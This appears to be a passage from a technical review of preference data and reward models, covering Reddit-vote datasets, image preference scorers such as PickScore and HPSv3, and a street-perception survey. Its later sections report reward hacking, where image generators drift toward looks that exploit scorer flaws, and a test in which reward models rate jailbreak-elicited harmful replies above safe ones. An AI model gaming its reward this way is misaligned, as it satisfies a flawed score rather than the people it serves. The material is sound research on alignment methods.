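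A well-calibrated model with 72.5% accuracy extracts between 0.15 and 0.45 bits per pair. It extracts 0.15 if it is equally confident about every pair, and 0.45 if it is certain about 45% of the pairs and guesses the rest. Either way, more than half of the initial uncertainty about the label remains. PaLM 2 is more accurate, which suggests that it can use more information from the same comments.

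The same calculation works for a single pair, where the information is 1 + log₂ p and p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The result is 0.85 bits when p is 0.9 and −2.32 bits when p is 0.1. A negative result means the model would have done better without reading the comments. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the most negative examples in other datasets were mislabelled. In SHP, a negative value might also mean that users voted for a joke. A high value doesn't show that a label is right, because a model can also predict the label from the habits of late commenters.

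### What people vote for

The Stanford team chose forums where they expected users to value helpful answers, but people upvote comments for other reasons too. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones in seven datasets. They trained a network to break down the differences between replies into a few recurring features, had a language model describe each feature, and measured how often replies with that feature were preferred, adjusting for length.

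In SHP, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 percentage points more often. Comments with definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often, those with slang 7 points, and those with jokes in place of advice 3 points. Annotators for HH-RLHF, by contrast, tended to reject informal and joking replies. The timing rule could explain some of the SHP correlations. If people tend to post anecdotes late in a discussion, anecdotes will win more often in SHP even if readers don't particularly like them.

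Much of what predicts the votes appears early in a comment. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), a reward model trained on whole SHP comments reached 79.1% accuracy. Cutting the comments to half their length gave 80.5%, and cutting them to a quarter still gave 75.9%. This may be because good answers tend to begin well, or because voters don't read to the end.

Voters also influence one another, because Reddit displays the vote totals. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a similar site, in which more than 100,000 comments randomly received an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. Comments that started with an upvote were more likely to attract further upvotes. Those that started with a downvote attracted more downvotes and more upvotes, so their final ratings were about the same as those of untouched comments.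 *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?* points out that it can be hard to tell from the content alone whether something deserves a vote, so copying earlier votes may be a reasonable habit.

The timing rule doesn't correct for this herding. A later comment can overtake an earlier one of equal quality because its first reader happened to like it. The Stanford team warns that people voting without seeing the totals might have preferred different comments.

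SHP doesn't record who voted. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so their votes may not reflect what other people find helpful. Votes are also a poor guide to whether a comment is true, since most comments cite no sources, except in the history forum, where moderators expect citations. The answer that readers liked best may be bad advice for someone with a legal question.

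### SHP-2 and other data from forum votes

In 2023 the Stanford group extended the dataset. *SHP-2* has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, 70 from Reddit and 59 from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers relaxed some of their filters for StackExchange because its moderation is stricter. They kept answers with negative vote totals because these are more likely to be wrong than abusive, so a model can learn from them as examples of bad answers.

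In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Reddit, StackExchange and Quora. They paired answers to the same question by vote total, without a timing rule, and trained a separate model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs from each site. The StackExchange model predicted people's choices between chatbot replies with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. The researchers then trained larger models on 15 million StackExchange pairs. More data made the models better at spotting flawed answers but not at predicting subjective preferences.

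Two of Wang and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with Stanford's advice. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network, so preferences can transfer between subjects better than SHP's results suggest. Wang and colleagues also concluded that the gap between vote totals makes no difference to training data quality, though their results were mixed. Models trained on pairs that differed by only one or two votes scored 79.9% on the RewardBench benchmark, against 84% to 86% for larger gaps, but did best on another benchmark.

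### Training chatbots on SHP

Researchers still use SHP to represent human preferences. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), it is the only human-labelled dataset of the four tested. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses data from four of SHP's forums and scores the trained models' replies with SteamSHP-Large. This test is lenient because SteamSHP learned from the same Reddit votes and may share their biases.

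Sidahmed and colleagues used an SHP reward model to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning. A language model, asked which answer Reddit readers would upvote, picked the chatbot's replies over a baseline's 63% of the time. The prompt included a reminder that people also upvote entertaining answers. The result therefore shows greater appeal to a simulated Reddit audience, which is not quite the same as greater helpfulness.

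In *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on several preference datasets. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. Another language model judged the helpfulness of the models' replies against preferred replies from HH-RLHF. All three models did worse after both stages of training on SHP than before either stage. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared chatbot replies under explicit guidelines, improved steadily with more data.

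Banerjee and colleagues also followed Stanford's advice, using only pairs with a score ratio above 2 and one pair per post, from four question-and-answer forums, but this did not close the gap. They suggest that votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments don't sound like a chatbot's replies. They also suggest that SHP gives models an inconsistent target, since the models trained on it produced replies of widely varying length.

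Their experiment can't separate these explanations. A model that learned to imitate Reddit comments may lose to a polished chatbot reply even if every SHP label is correct. A fairer test of the labels would use SHP only to train a reward model, then check whether it gives the more helpful of two chatbot replies a higher score.

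## Rating photographs and generated images

Researchers who study the beauty of photographs have traditionally asked people to rate photographs rather than compare them. The best-known collection of these ratings is AVA, which Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin published in 2012. It contains about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website that runs photography contests. An average of about 200 people rated each photograph from 1 to 10, and its score is the mean of their ratings.

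Predictors trained on these ratings estimate the score of a new photograph from its pixels. Some, such as *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017), estimate what share of people would give each rating from 1 to 10, not just the average. This distinguishes a photograph that everyone finds middling from one that people either love or hate. NIMA's loss measures how far votes would have to move along the scale for the predicted shares to match the real ones, so predicting 6 when everyone said 5 is penalized less than predicting 10. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, later trained a widely used aesthetic predictor on AVA and other ratings, including some of generated images.

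### What comparisons fix and what they give up

People use rating scales differently. Suppose Anna would give photograph X a 7 and photograph Y an 8, while Ben, who is harsher, would give them a 3 and a 4. If Anna rates only X and Ben rates only Y, X scores 7 and Y scores 4, although both people prefer Y. A comparison avoids this problem because each person judges both photographs by their own standard. AVA reduces it by averaging hundreds of ratings for each photograph, but collecting that many for every image a generator can produce would be too expensive.

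Comparisons don't show how good an image is in absolute terms, since the better of two bad images still wins. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate each generated image on seven-point scales and tick boxes for particular faults, then rank all the images made from the same prompt. The researchers trained their scoring function on the rankings and used the ratings and ticked faults to find out what was wrong with the images. Rankings within a prompt could not have shown that about 21% of the images had distorted bodies, or that abstract prompts got the lowest average ratings.

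In Gu and colleagues' survey of street images, students agreed more when comparing images than when rating them, but ratings produced reliable averages from fewer answers. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger when few people judge each item, as with generated images.

### PickScore, from prompt to loss

In a typical dataset for text-to-image systems, each record contains a prompt, two images and a choice. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected such records for *Pick-a-Pic* through a free web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks the better one or calls a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. The researchers also tried showing four images, and two images without a tie option, but people used the app more and agreed more often with two images and a tie option.

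Users compared images generated from their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. The training data contain 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users. A later release has more than a million.

The scoring function, PickScore, starts from CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match images with their captions. It computes a score in three steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
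2. An image encoder turns the image into an embedding of the same length.
3. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by a constant T, which it also learns.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt's embedding is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the first image's is (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), the second image's is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and T is 100. The scores are

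s₁ = 100 × (0.15 + 0.06 + 0.01) = 22

s₂ = 100 × (0.15 + 0.04 + 0.02) = 21.

PickScore converts these into the probability that the user picks the first image:

q₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂) = σ(1) = 0.731.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss compares the predicted probabilities, q₁ and q₂ = 1 − q₁, with target values p₁ and p₂:

loss = p₁ × ln(p₁ / q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂ / q₂).

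The targets are 1 and 0 if the user picked the first image, 0 and 1 if they picked the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 for a tie. (A term with a target of 0 counts as 0.) In the example, the three possible answers have these effects:

| User's answer | Loss | Slope for the first image's score | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.313 | −0.269 | Widens the gap |
| Tie | 0.120 | 0.231 | Narrows the gap |
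| Second image | 1.313 | 0.731 | Narrows the gap more |

When the user makes a choice, the loss is −log σ(s(c) − s(r)), the same loss that developers use for chatbot replies. A tie counts as half a choice for each image, the rule Christiano and colleagues used for video clips.

As in the language case, scores on different prompts aren't comparable, and learning a separate score for each item would fail. An image leaves the screen as soon as it loses, so the last one remaining is unbeaten, ties aside. Training took 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, or 512,000 in total, slightly less than one pass through the data.

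PickScore differs from a language reward model in two ways. It encodes the prompt and the image separately and combines them only at the end, whereas a language reward model reads the prompt and the reply together. Kirstain and colleagues also gave each comparison less weight if its prompt appeared in many, to keep the model from fitting a few popular prompts too closely.

On 500 test comparisons, PickScore scored 70.5% and human judges scored 68.0%, which the researchers call superhuman performance. However, the judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what the original user had in mind. With only 500 comparisons, each score also has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

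The scoring rule makes these figures hard to compare with ordinary pairwise accuracy. A model could predict a tie, and it earned half a point if either its prediction or the user's label, but not both, was a tie. The baseline for random answers was 56.8%, not 50%. A model that always predicted a tie would also score 56.8% if users had labeled 13.6% of the pairs as ties. LAION's aesthetic predictor scored 56.8% too, probably because it did best by always predicting a tie.

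Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so researchers can use it to model individual tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons and tests it on 50 held-out pairs from that user.

### The other main models

The table lists the main preference models for generated images. HPS stands for Human Preference Score.

| Model | Comparisons collected | Who chose | Starting model |
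|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | Trained annotators | BLIP |
| HPS (2023) | 25,000 | Members of a Discord channel | CLIP |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | Users of the web app | CLIP |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 | Annotators | CLIP |
| Multi-dimensional Preference Score (2024) | 918,000 | Annotators | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL |

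For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional company and rejected applicants who often disagreed with the researchers. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt by how well they matched the prompt, how realistic and well made they were, and whether they were harmless. The instructions covered conflicts between these criteria. For example, a less toxic image should usually rank above one that matches the prompt better.

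The annotators sorted the images into five slots, with at most two images in each. Images in the same slot were tied, and the researchers trained only on pairs with a winner. Nine images therefore produced four ties and 32 usable comparisons.

ImageReward builds on BLIP, which combines information from the text and the image before the final layers compute a score. This is closer to how language reward models work. It uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss and reached 65.1% accuracy on 6,399 test comparisons. In a separate sample of 778 pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The model is therefore about as good as another annotator at predicting an annotator's choice. As with HH-RLHF, accuracy rose slowly with more data, from 63.1% with 1,000 training prompts to 65.1% with 8,000.

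The first Human Preference Score used choices that people had already made for their own purposes. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, gathered them from a Discord channel where members generated several images from a prompt and picked a favourite. For HPSv2, annotators ranked images from a wide range of generators, and the researchers used ChatGPT to clean up the prompts, which often contained strings of style words.

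*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) collected separate human judgments of beauty, match to the prompt, detail and overall quality. Its Multi-dimensional Preference Score uses one network for all four criteria. For each one, the network hides the irrelevant words of the prompt and scores the image against the rest. This model and HPSv2 use the same type of training loss as PickScore.

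*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added images from newer generators and about 58,000 high-quality photographs as examples of how good an image can look. Annotators first had to agree with a group of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair on beauty, match to the prompt and overall coherence. The researchers report average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the HPSv2 data. They also added choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made on Discord.

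For training, the HPSv3 researchers kept only annotated pairs with agreement above 95%. This removes mistakes but also evidence that some images are about equally good, so the scores aren't a guide to how often one person would choose each image. For example, HPSv3 gives the generator Kolors an average score of 10.55 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average of −0.24. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large would mean odds of nearly 50,000 to 1 in favor of Kolors.

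### Predicting a score and its uncertainty

HPSv3 doesn't use the plain formula. It predicts two numbers for each image, an average score μ and a spread τ, and treats the score as a random draw from a normal distribution with that average and spread. The probability that people choose the first image is the average of σ(r₁ − r₂) over all possible draws r₁ and r₂. There is no exact formula for this average, but a standard approximation is

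P ≈ σ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(τ₁² + τ₂²) / 8)), where π is 3.1416.

A larger spread moves the probability towards 50%. Suppose the average scores of two images differ by 2. With no spread, people have an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scored image, and the loss is 2.13 if they choose the other one. If each image has a spread of 2, the probability falls to about 73% and the loss for choosing the lower-scored image falls to about 1.3. An unexpected label on a difficult pair therefore has less influence on training.

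Thurstone's Case V assumes the same spread for every item, whereas HPSv3 learns to predict a spread from each image and its prompt. Unlike the spread of ratings that NIMA predicts, this spread may reflect the model's uncertainty as well as disagreement between people. A choice between two images doesn't show whether uncertainty or disagreement is responsible.

Ma and colleagues found that, with the same starting model, the new loss raised accuracy over a plain one by 2.2 percentage points on Pick-a-Pic and by less than one point on three other test sets. The starting model mattered much more. On the HPSv3 test, CLIP reached 63.5%, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.9%.

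### Accuracy depends on the test

Ma and colleagues also report accuracy for most of the models on four test sets. The columns give the percentage of human choices that each model predicted.

| Model | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
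| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| HPS | 63.8 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Multi-dimensional Preference Score | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

Measured accuracy depends as much on the test as on the model. HPSv3's accuracy ranges from 66.8% to 85.4% across tests, and PickScore clearly beats HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it on the HPSv2 test. The Pick-a-Pic figures for the older models match those that Kirstain and colleagues published, which include half points for ties.

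The aesthetic predictor's results show how much the tests differ in what they measure. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, yet it beats ImageReward on the HPSv2 test, so many of the choices in that test must depend on how attractive the images are, regardless of the prompt.

A model that judges pairs poorly can also rank generators well, because averaging over thousands of images cancels out many errors. When Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators, the aesthetic predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the human one, compared with 0.77 for ImageReward's and 0.94 for HPSv3's.

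### Training generators on the scores

The simplest way to use a score is to generate many images and keep the one that scores highest. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the random starting point and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human judges preferred the image with the highest PickScore to an ordinary image from the same generator 71.4% of the time, and to the image the aesthetic predictor rated highest 85.1% of the time.

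Generating 100 images to keep one is expensive, so Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to train the generator itself. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. Standard RLHF needs the probability of each output, which this kind of generator doesn't provide. The researchers used the slope of the score instead. Their method, ReFL, works like this:

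1. The generator runs most of the way through its 40 steps and stops at a random point among the last ten.
2. It estimates the finished picture from there, and ImageReward scores the estimate.
3. Training adjusts the generator in the direction that raises the score.

The generator also continues to train on ordinary captioned images. This keeps it from changing too much, as the KL penalty does for chatbots.

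When people ranked the results for 466 prompts from real users, ReFL's images beat the original generator's 58.8% of the time. For 90 prompts designed to be difficult, the figure was 58.5%.

Another method, RAFT, repeatedly generates images, keeps those with the highest ImageReward scores and trains the generator on them. The trained generator's win rate against the original was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Chatbots also get worse when they are optimised too hard for a high score.

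### Drift in brightness and colour

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. With images, it can appear as a drift towards a particular look. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Follow-Your-Preference* for inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of an image, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *Follow-Your-Preference++*.

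The researchers compared nine scoring models, including ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3. For each damaged image, an inpainting system produced 16 candidates. A scoring model picked the best and the worst, and the system trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The researchers did this with two systems, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 rate the results out of 100. In a check on 500 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2, 80% for both PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, and 77% for ImageReward.

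HPSv2 pushed BrushNet towards bright light, busy compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore led to darker, simpler and more muted images. GPT-4 also scored these three qualities:

| Scoring model used to train BrushNet | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| All nine models combined | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |

The better scoring model depended on the system being trained. BrushNet's images are already vivid, and in the main comparison, training with PickScore raised its overall rating from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images, and HPSv2 helped it slightly more than PickScore did. The gaps between the two scoring models on FLUX.1 Fill were only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

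To find the source of the drift, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 score 1,000 pairs from each model's training data. In the HPSv2 data, the winning images scored higher than the losing ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data, none of the differences exceeded 0.25 points. These results could explain why HPSv2 favours vivid images, but not why PickScore would favour muted ones.

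In examples from Ma and colleagues, PickScore had the opposite effect, leading to colours that were too saturated. They used several scoring models to improve images over repeated rounds, each starting from the previous winner. The direction of the drift may therefore depend on the generator and the procedure as well as on the scoring model.

Scores that favor vivid images partly reflect what people like. Kirstain and colleagues found that people usually like the more vivid images that generators produce when set to follow the prompt more strictly. Problems arise when training makes images more vivid than any that people judged.

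Checking one scoring model with another can miss this. As BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill trained on more data chosen by HPSv2, their scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor generally improved, but their ratings from GPT-4 eventually fell. The researchers suspect that the scoring models share some biases.

### Combining several scoring models

Shen and colleagues tried to cancel out the biases by ranking the 16 candidates under each of the nine scoring models and averaging the ranks. Ranks are comparable across models even when their scores have very different scales. Ignoring ties, an image's average rank depends only on how many other candidates it beats under each model, so it amounts to a win rate like those in Place Pulse, with scoring models in place of human voters.

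The combined ranking was among the best choices for both BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. In a blind test with 30 volunteers, BrushNet trained this way won 40% of comparisons, tied 43% and lost 17%, apparently against the original BrushNet. The corresponding figures for FLUX.1 Fill were 45%, 40% and 15%.

Combining the models didn't end reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues found that it remained a problem, and tried several changes:

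- Leaving out VQAScore, one of the weakest scoring models, raised GPT-4's rating of FLUX.1 Fill from 87.6 to 89.0.
- Giving more weight to scoring models that had produced better results according to GPT-4 raised it to 89.2. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 both set the weights and judged the outcome.
- Training the system to match the size of the difference in win rates, rather than only which image won, raised it to 88.5.

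The last method amplified biases that the scoring models shared, so the researchers gave more weight to two general image-text models to offset them. Averaging can cancel biases that point in different directions, but not those that most of the models share.

### The leading models in 2026

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to HPSv3 and reports the highest accuracy on several recent tests. The new model reached 86.7% on the HPSv3 test, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 70.8%. But HPSv3 is still more accurate on Pick-a-Pic (72.8% against 70.5%), and the Multi-dimensional Preference Score is more accurate on the ImageReward test (67.5% against 66.0%). These figures come from the models' own developers.

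The new model learned from 212,000 comparisons between images by Qwen-Image, a more recent generator. Annotators answered separate questions about beauty and match to the prompt. Both images in a pair came from the same generator, which is also the case when a reward model is used to train a generator.

The researchers removed any human label that both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with, about 97,000 of 309,000 labels, or 31%. HPSv3 matched roughly three-quarters of the remaining labels. If the test pairs were filtered at the same rate, HPSv3 matched only about half of the original human labels, which is no better than guessing. The filter may have removed many careless answers, but it also makes the test easier for models that judge images as those two models do. The new model's scores of 79.1% for beauty and 88.1% for match to the prompt are therefore probably higher than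 its agreement with the annotators' original labels.

The 10-point gain on the HPSv3 test also calls for some caution. Nearly all of it came from a second stage of training, which added a component that estimates how capable an image's generator is. Many pairs in the HPSv3 data come from two different generators, so a model could predict many choices by recognising the stronger generator, without comparing the images closely. This can explain only part of the gain at most, because the second stage also raised accuracy on pairs from a single generator.

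The second stage was meant to solve a problem in reinforcement learning. As a generator improves, its images for a given prompt become more alike, and HPSv3 gives them increasingly similar scores. The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, while the new model's rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But a wider spread doesn't by itself show better judgement, since doubling every score would double the spread without changing any ranking. The new model also receives the current stage of training as an input and learned to spread its scores more at later stages. When the researchers changed only this input and kept the same images, the spread still grew.

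Human judgements provide better evidence that the new scores are useful. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen-Image with the same settings, using a different model's scores for each. Twelve people then compared the copies' images on 100 prompts and preferred those from the copy trained with HPSv3++ in 77.5% of comparisons.

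## SPECS: whether one score can represent different groups of people

A pooled score can hide disagreement. If women find a street threatening and men don't, a middling safety score describes neither group. Salesses and colleagues found no sign of such differences in Place Pulse 1.0, but most of their participants were men, and the Place Pulse 2.0 researchers collected no demographic data.

*Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Street Perception Evaluation Considering Socioeconomics (SPECS), a dataset from a survey designed to find group differences.

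### A thousand people and 400 photographs

A market research company recruited 200 people in each of five places: Santiago in Chile, the greater Amsterdam area, Nigeria, Singapore, and San Francisco with nearby Santa Clara. Half were women, and most had lived in their city for more than five years. Participants gave their age, gender, household income, education and ethnicity, and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire.

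The photographs showed the centres of Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco, with 80 from each city. The survey did not show where they were taken. Participants answered the six Place Pulse 2.0 questions and four new ones: which place they would want to live near, and which looked better for walking, better for cycling, and greener. They could also answer that two places were the same.

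Each person compared five pairs per question, which gave images an average of 25 comparisons each. That is enough for a stable Q-score by Gu and colleagues' standard of 22, but dividing people into groups leaves fewer comparisons per image. The 100 women in one country made only 500 comparisons per question, or 2.5 per image. Quintana and colleagues kept an image in a group's results only if it had at least four comparisons, which probably left about a quarter of the images. Some age groups may have been compared using as few as ten images.

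Four comparisons give little information about an image. If an image would be chosen by a group half the time in the long run, its observed win rate over four comparisons has a standard error of 25 percentage points. That error alone moves the Q-score by about 0.8 points.

### Which differences were significant

The researchers tested whether groups differed in their average Q-scores. They found eight significant differences between demographic groups.

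| Characteristic | Participants | Question | Groups that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | All five countries | Safer | Women and men |
| Gender | United States | Live nearby | Women and men |
| Gender | Nigeria | Better to cycle | Women and men |
| Age | Netherlands | Better to cycle | 21–29 and over 50 |
| Income | United States | Safer | Lower and middle |
| Income | United States | Safer | Lower and upper |
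| Education | United States | Safer | Bachelor's and postgraduate degrees |
| Ethnicity | United States | Livelier | Asian or Pacific Islander and white |

No demographic groups differed significantly within Chile or Singapore, or on the boring and depressing questions. Seven more differences appeared between people with high and low scores on a personality trait, such as extraversion. Another four appeared between groups defined by combinations of gender, age and income, but two of these used a minimum of only five images per group.

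Some of these results are probably due to chance. Five characteristics, ten questions and six sets of participants (each country, and everyone together) make 300 possible tests. If no groups really differed, about 15 of these would still be significant at the 5% threshold. Small samples ruled out some tests, but even 160 tests would produce about eight significant results by chance. The researchers mention no correction for running so many tests.

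A bigger problem is that average Q-scores can't show whether two groups prefer the same streets. Suppose women ranked the photographs in exactly the opposite order from men. The two groups would give the same set of scores to different photographs, and their averages would be identical. Every decisive comparison produces one win and one loss, so a group's average stays close to 5 whatever its tastes. If the group calls a share t of pairs equal, the average is roughly

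5 − 1.67t.

A group that calls 20% of pairs equal will therefore average about 0.17 points less than one that calls 10% equal, even if the two groups agree about every other pair. The significant differences could come from habits like this, or from which images happened to reach four comparisons. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference in Chile or Singapore doesn't show that groups there agree.

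Salesses and colleagues used a better test. They correlated two groups' scores for the same images and compared that correlation with the one between random groups. SPECS is public and has a more diverse sample, so researchers could run the same test on it, although the small number of comparisons per image would still limit the results.

*It is not always greener on the other side* (Quintana, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the greenness question, found that demographics and personality did not matter significantly, but place of residence did. The study compared people's scores with the share of each photograph that showed vegetation. The overall correlation was 0.64, but correlations for particular groups and cities ranged from 0.19 for Americans judging Singapore to 0.70 for Chileans judging Amsterdam. Some of this range comes from the photographs rather than the people, because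 all five groups' scores for Singapore were only weakly related to measured greenery.

### How residents judged their own city

Participants in Santiago scored the other four cities 0.48 standard deviations higher than their own for beauty, and rated Santiago more boring and depressing. Participants from San Francisco and Santa Clara scored San Francisco higher than the other cities on most positive questions, by up to 0.31 standard deviations. Amsterdam participants preferred their own city for walking and cycling but thought it slightly less safe. Results from Nigeria and Singapore were mixed.

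Quintana and colleagues suggest that people judge other places by what they are used to at home. Dutch participants, for example, may expect good cycle paths everywhere. But participants as a whole also gave Amsterdam the highest median on every positive question, so its residents may have liked it for the same reasons as everyone else. To isolate an effect of living there, one would have to compare residents' scores for Amsterdam with outsiders'. The article describes in two different ways how it scaled the scores, and only one would make that comparison.

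### Does a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 overrate streets?

Quintana and colleagues also scored the photographs with a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0. The model's median scores were higher than the participants' by 15% for safety, 24% for wealth, 38% for beauty and 71% for liveliness. Its median was 32% lower for boredom and about the same for depressing streets. They concluded that the model overestimates positive qualities and underestimates negative ones.

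The methods section undermines this conclusion. The model, which the Global Streetscapes project also uses, is a classifier. Its score is its confidence that an image belongs in the top class, multiplied by 10. It was trained on only the top and bottom 5% of Place Pulse 2.0 images for each question, so a street that looks a little better than average could score 9. The participants' Q-scores average about 5 by construction. A gap between the medians therefore does not show that the model is wrong, even though both scales run from 0 to 10.

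Even two sets of real Q-scores would be hard to compare this way because, as Quintana and colleagues note, Q-scores are valid only within the pool of ratings that produced them.

They recommend retraining such models on local data, which may still be good advice. A direct test would check, for each country, how often the model gives the higher score to the image that participants chose. This pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

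### What a single fit does to mixed groups

When groups disagree, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an item's average chance of being chosen over the other items. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for unlimited comparisons of random pairs. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing.

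The result follows because the best-fitting scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. When all items face the same opponents equally often, an item with more predicted wins must have a higher score.

For example, suppose 60% of people rank three streets A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. With C's score set to 0, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55.

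| Choice | Share of people who make it | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score although 60% of people prefer A to B. This could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last and 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on C being in the survey and on how often the survey shows each pair. If people compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would tie. If they compared A with B even more often, A would come first.

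When users disagree, the ranking of two replies can depend on how often a third appears in the dataset, even with infinitely many comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally common types of user disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. Raising a third reply's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses their ranking. In another example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, although they have a lower average value across the three types.

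Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards strategic answers. In the street example, the 60% could claim to prefer C to B. B's win rate would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A in first place with 60%.

Choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The minority who need the grants would benefit greatly from the information, but a model fitted to everyone's choices together gives it a low score. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

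Pooling does give that ranking if each person's departure from the average is independent from item to item and follows the same distribution for every item, as with ordinary random error. An underpass that frightens some people and leaves others indifferent would break the second condition if most other streets divided people less.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each item, much as HPSv3 does for images. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which includes both helpfulness and harmlessness choices. When a model is trained on both, its input doesn't include which question a worker answered, so the question is hidden context.

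The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the researchers checked whether a model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Scoring model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
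| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

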